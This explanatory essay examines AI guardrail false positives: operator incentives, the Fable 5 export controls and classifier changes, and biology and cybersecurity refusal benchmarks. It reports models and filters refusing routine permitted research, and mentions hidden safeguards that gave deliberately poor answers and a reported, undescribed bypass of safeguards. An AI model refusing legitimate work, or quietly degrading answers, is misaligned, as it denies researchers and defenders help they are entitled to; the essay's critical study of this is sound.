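A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm should pass if we count the harm and lost benefit to everyone, but the operator in the second row blocks it because it bears a quarter of the harm and only 1 percent of the lost benefit. Victims of misuse can sue, and newspapers can report what happened to them, but nobody can identify the patient who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year earlier.

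Losing customers gives the operator a reason to block less. In the third row, one wrongful block in 20 drives away a customer worth $190, which adds $9.50 to the operator's average cost per wrongful block and brings its threshold close to the socially best one. This incentive is weak when the blocked users are few or have no comparable product to switch to. In the last row, victims can seldom trace the harm to the operator, so it blocks too little.

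Both pressures affected Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method gave access only to routine defensive work that less capable models could also do. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model, and because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging requests from programmers who had nothing to do with the bypass.

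Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A blocked query normally goes to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Biologists got worse service so that everyone else could have the model sooner.

In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks. That figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it does not measure the change in the false positive rate. Most of the reduction was in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. An update like this can leave the remaining blocks more concentrated in one group. If professional biologists had made 10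 of every 100 blocked requests before the update, and it had unblocked none of theirs, they would have made 10 of the remaining 15.

### One average, two experiences

A single threshold can produce a low average error rate while blocking a large share of one group's ordinary work. Suppose a chatbot receives a million harmless requests, and 1 percent of them come from specialists whose vocabulary resembles that of attackers:

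| Group | Harmless requests | False positive rate | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 0.1% | 990 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 4,990 |

The specialists send 1 percent of the requests and suffer 80 percent of the errors. A specialist who makes 20 requests a day loses eight of them, while any other user who makes 20 a day loses one every 50 days. A separate guarantee for specialists would expose the problem, but the operator could provide one only after identifying them as a group.

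The risk of a wrongful block also grows with the number of steps in an agent's task. If each step has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrongly blocked, about 40 percent of ten-step tasks stop before they are finished. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) points out that in automated protein design, a refusal at any step ends the whole process. It cites an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task.

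### Who gets refused in biology

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure refusals in biology, and they give very different impressions of how common wrongful ones are. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models on 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. They divided the prompts into three sets:

- The 249 *catastrophe avoidance* prompts cover the most dangerous knowledge, which models should refuse to give to almost everyone.
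- The 149 *dual-use* prompts concern legitimate research that somebody could misuse. Models should refuse these to the public but answer verified scientists.
- The 144 *related biology* prompts are harmless, though many are close to dangerous topics, and models should always answer them.

Each model received every prompt ten times, and three other language models judged whether the answer contained what the user had asked for. Refusal rates in the first two sets ranged from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7 percent. These two models' mistaken refusals were concentrated in the topics closest to the boundary, so a student of general biology would rarely get one.

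More protection did not always lead to more false positives. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the first two sets rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a newer comparison of 13 models, all of which answered at least 97.2 percent of the harmless prompts. But the second strictest of those models refused only 64.6 percent of the risky prompts, so the comparison provides little evidence about guardrails as strict as those of Sonnet 4.6.

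The other study from July 2026, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), found far more refusals. It tested 16 agents, each combining a model with the software that runs it, on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that each concealed a hazard, usually in an attached data file. Individual agents refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused a larger share of the routine tasks.

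One routine task asked for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, a step toward an antivenom. A hazardous task asked for help producing the protein in an attached file, without mentioning that the protein was a toxin. Wintermute and colleagues had written the hazardous tasks to avoid alarming words like "toxin", which partly explains why agents refused them less often than the routine tasks. Still, the refusal rates for the two kinds of task rose and fell together across the combinations (r = 0.91), as one would expect if the providers' filters reacted mainly to wording. Most refusals came from these filters, before the model had examined the data. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 percent of routine tasks and the model refused another 4 percent.

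The two July studies differ partly because they count different things as mistakes. Marshall and colleagues treat refusing a dual-use prompt as correct for the general public. Such a refusal may hinder a virologist without verified access as much as a mistaken one would, but the over-refusal rate doesn't include it. Wintermute and colleagues count a refusal as a mistake if the research is of a kind that has been published, although they accept that a developer might reasonably refuse some of it. They note that such a developer would be applying a stricter standard than scientific journals do.

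Weidener and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a prompt's subject on refusals from the effect of its task. They wrote 47 groups of three prompts. The prompts in each group involved the same kind of protein-design work, but one had a harmless target, one a borderline target and one a dual-use target. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. Grok 4.20 distinguished best between the risk levels, but six models refused more often overall, so a high refusal rate was not a reliable indicator of good judgement.

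Their dual-use prompts include a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. A model scores better for refusing it, but Wintermute and colleagues count refusing a similar request about cobra toxin as blocking routine work. A false positive rate in this field therefore depends on which research someone has already decided the public may do.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, a co-author of the study by Wintermute and colleagues, who said of using leading models for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration". Boyle has a professional stake in the issue, and his comment does not show how many other biologists share his experience.

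### Refusals to people defending computers

Security staff also need to use the same terms as attackers, because they study malicious programs and look for weaknesses in their own systems. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests to language models from a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of these requests, a figure that includes answers too general to be useful.

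| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest. They also refused more often when the request stated authorisation, for example "I'm on the blue team" (21.8 percent, compared with 11.6 percent without such a statement). Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate these statements with attackers, who often make false ones.

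The evidence that authorisation backfires is weaker than it first appears. Defenders may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when they expected trouble, so those requests may have been riskier. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) tested this by removing the authorisation statements, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. But the rewritten requests were the ones that the models had refused, and some might have succeeded on a second attempt without any change. The study's highest refusal rate, 50 percent for requests with both an attacker's word and an authorisation statement, is based on only about ten requests, judging by the published percentages.

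All three models in the study date from 2024, so the rates do not describe current systems. The difficulty remains, because an attacker can easily copy a line of text. Attackers can also use a model without safeguards, while a defender's employer may allow only approved products. A strict guardrail can then slow the defender more than the attacker.

### Language, dialect and region

False positives can also depend on how people write. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Guardrails for biology and cybersecurity could make similar errors. However, Marshall and colleagues did not test prompts in other languages, and none of the three biology benchmarks compares users by dialect.

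Weidener and colleagues tested for an effect of region, but only the region where a model's developer is based. They found an effect of the company but not of its location, although their sample included only one European model. A user's location can matter more once the operator starts checking identities.

### Verified access

If typed assurances are worthless, an operator can ask for evidence that is harder to fake, then apply a looser threshold to users who provide it. Suppose 10,000 honest users and 10 malicious ones each make the same borderline request, and the operator uses the threshold that counts everyone's costs, 1 in 4,000. Without an identity check, it has to refuse them all. With one, it can separate them:

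| Group | Honest users | Malicious users | Chance of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, no check | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,001 | block |
| Users who pass | 6,000 | 1 | 1 in 6,001 | allow |
| Users who do not pass | 4,000 | 9 | 1 in 445 | block |
| Users who pass, if three attackers get credentials | 6,000 | 3 | 1 in 2,001 | block |

The check frees 6,000 honest users. It also makes the other 4,000 look more dangerous, because they now share a group with nearly all the attackers, and a consistent operator would treat them more strictly. The benefit also depends on very few attackers getting through, since two more successful impostors would be enough to justify blocking everyone again.

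Marshall and colleagues recommend verified access for their dual-use set, but warn that users may share credentials, attackers may impersonate institutions, and some institutions supervise their staff poorly. A check can also confirm who someone is without revealing what they intend.

OpenAI requires institutions to do much of this work. An organisation that applies through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* has to prove its identity and show that its research fits its mission. It must also have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who monitors access. It has to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and compensate OpenAI for third-party claims that result from use that breaches the terms. OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion without a refund.

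These terms shift part of the consequences of misuse from the operator to the institution. That gives institutions a reason to supervise their staff, but also the incentive to be too cautious that OpenAI had before. A university that would be held responsible for a breach, and gains little from giving one more researcher access, may turn down a legitimate request that OpenAI would have accepted. A small company may be unable to meet the conditions.

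Access can also have several levels. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery level for everyday scientific work and a Research level, requiring further review, for more advanced projects. OpenAI monitors use more strictly at the Discovery level, where it has vetted users less thoroughly. It also has two access levels for cybersecurity, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic runs verification programmes for life scientists and security teams, and it offers Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for both fields, only to vetted organisations.

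### People the checks leave out

Honest users can fail a check for reasons that have little to do with danger:

- **Affiliation.** OpenAI's biology programme is for organisations, so an independent researcher has no institution to vouch for them.
- **Country.** Rosalind's academic plan is open only to laboratories at US universities. OpenAI also requires a physical government identity document from a supported country when it verifies people who represent organisations using its programming interface.
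- **Money.** Individuals who want access for cybersecurity need a paid plan and a hardware security key, according to OpenAI.
- **Privacy.** The identity check may include a selfie, and applicants for biology access have to describe their research, which a company may want to keep secret.

Subsidies can reduce some of these burdens. Anthropic offers scientists a special team plan, but only the head of a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution can register. Any researcher can apply for a separate grant of up to $50,000 in credits per project. Credits do not unblock a request, but Anthropic said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions under a programme for rare-disease research. An exemption tied to a grant helps only the researchers the operator chose to fund, not others doing the same work.

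### Reasons, appeals and paid review

Users can contest a block only if they know it happened. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards against certain work on building advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic made them visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden restriction is particularly harmful to a researcher, who may mistake a deliberately poor answer for the model's best and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

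For other blocks, Fable 5's users see a notice and can send feedback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before any answer appears, and says that charging for them disrupts coordinated attacks. It also says that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Still, a biologist whose harmless request is blocked this way pays for both the refused request and the weaker model's answer.

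A notice helps little if nobody can reverse the decision. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, a user reports losing access to cybersecurity features after about two months. Support staff said they could not explain or override the result, and the user cancelled the subscription. In another post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports passing the identity check but still being refused access for personal research outside their job. The researcher says Anthropic's programme accepted them immediately. The two posts show that users can be left without recourse, but not how often this happens.

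Appeals also help the operator, which has few other ways to find out about wrongful blocks. In the earlier example with 4,990 wrongly blocked requests, suppose the classifier also blocks 100 harmful ones. If a tenth of the honest users and all the attackers appeal, there are about 600 cases to review. At $25 each, this costs about $15,000, or 1.5 cents for each of the million requests. An operator that pays for the reviews spreads this cost over all its customers, while one that charges an appeal fee makes the blocked group pay for the classifier's errors.

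Review has its own risks. A sixth of these appeals come from attackers, and if reviewers wrongly approve 5 percent of those, five harmful requests get through. An appeal that takes a week is also useless to somebody whose network is under attack. Access approved in advance is more helpful for urgent work, provided it isn't revoked. OpenAI warns that it may temporarily revoke access when an organisation's traffic looks suspicious, and defenders are perhaps most likely to lose access this way in the middle of an incident.

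### Who has to prove what?

These arrangements reflect a dispute over who should lose out when nobody can prove whether something is safe. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 include what it calls a safety margin, which blocks requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic explains that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to pass, so in effect the user has to show that it is safe. Marshall and colleagues instead want nearly all biological knowledge to stay open, and they ask those who would restrict it to define a small dangerous part.

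People who favour Anthropic's approach can point out that the potential victims never agreed to the risk and do not know that anyone has made the request. If the operator waits for proof of danger, the proof may be a catastrophe. The user also knows the purpose of the request best, and a scientist with a laboratory can often document it easily.

The main objection to making users prove that a blocked action is safe is that they rarely can, because the block prevents the trials that could supply evidence. The operator has the classifier scores, logs and staff to test alternatives. If the operator never has to justify a restriction, it has little reason to look for a narrower one.

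If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a block mostly inconveniences honest users. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model Marshall and colleagues tested, answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse to answer for the public. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the most capable closed models only about four months ahead of open ones, which anyone can download and run. But Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, and a stronger model may give help that no other model can, as Anthropic says Fable 5 does in biology.

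Anthropic used the argument about alternatives in the dispute over export controls, when it was the one being restricted. It tested other models and reported that they could do what Fable 5 had done. It now proposes to rate bypasses partly by how much they add to what existing tools can do. The same test could apply to its own blocks, which would require the operator to show that a refused answer gives an attacker something new. Putting this burden on the operator seems fair, since the operator can make that comparison and the user usually cannot. The operator could easily show this for the most dangerous requests.

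A test in US law divides the burden similarly. Under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, a person must first show that a federal rule substantially burdens their religious practice. The government must then show that applying the rule to that person furthers a compelling interest and is the least restrictive means of doing so. The Supreme Court applied a similar statute for prisoners in *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015). An Arkansas prison had forbidden a Muslim prisoner to grow a half-inch beard, partly because he might hide contraband in it. The Court ruled unanimously for the prisoner, noting that the prison already searched hair and clothing and had not shown why it could not search a beard.

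These statutes bind governments, not companies that sell access to a model. The legal test is also weaker than the control theorists' definition, because a court compares a rule only with the alternatives presented to it, not with every possible safe rule. If an operator had to meet the same standard for a ban on virology questions, it would have to show why checking a researcher's laboratory would protect the public less effectively.
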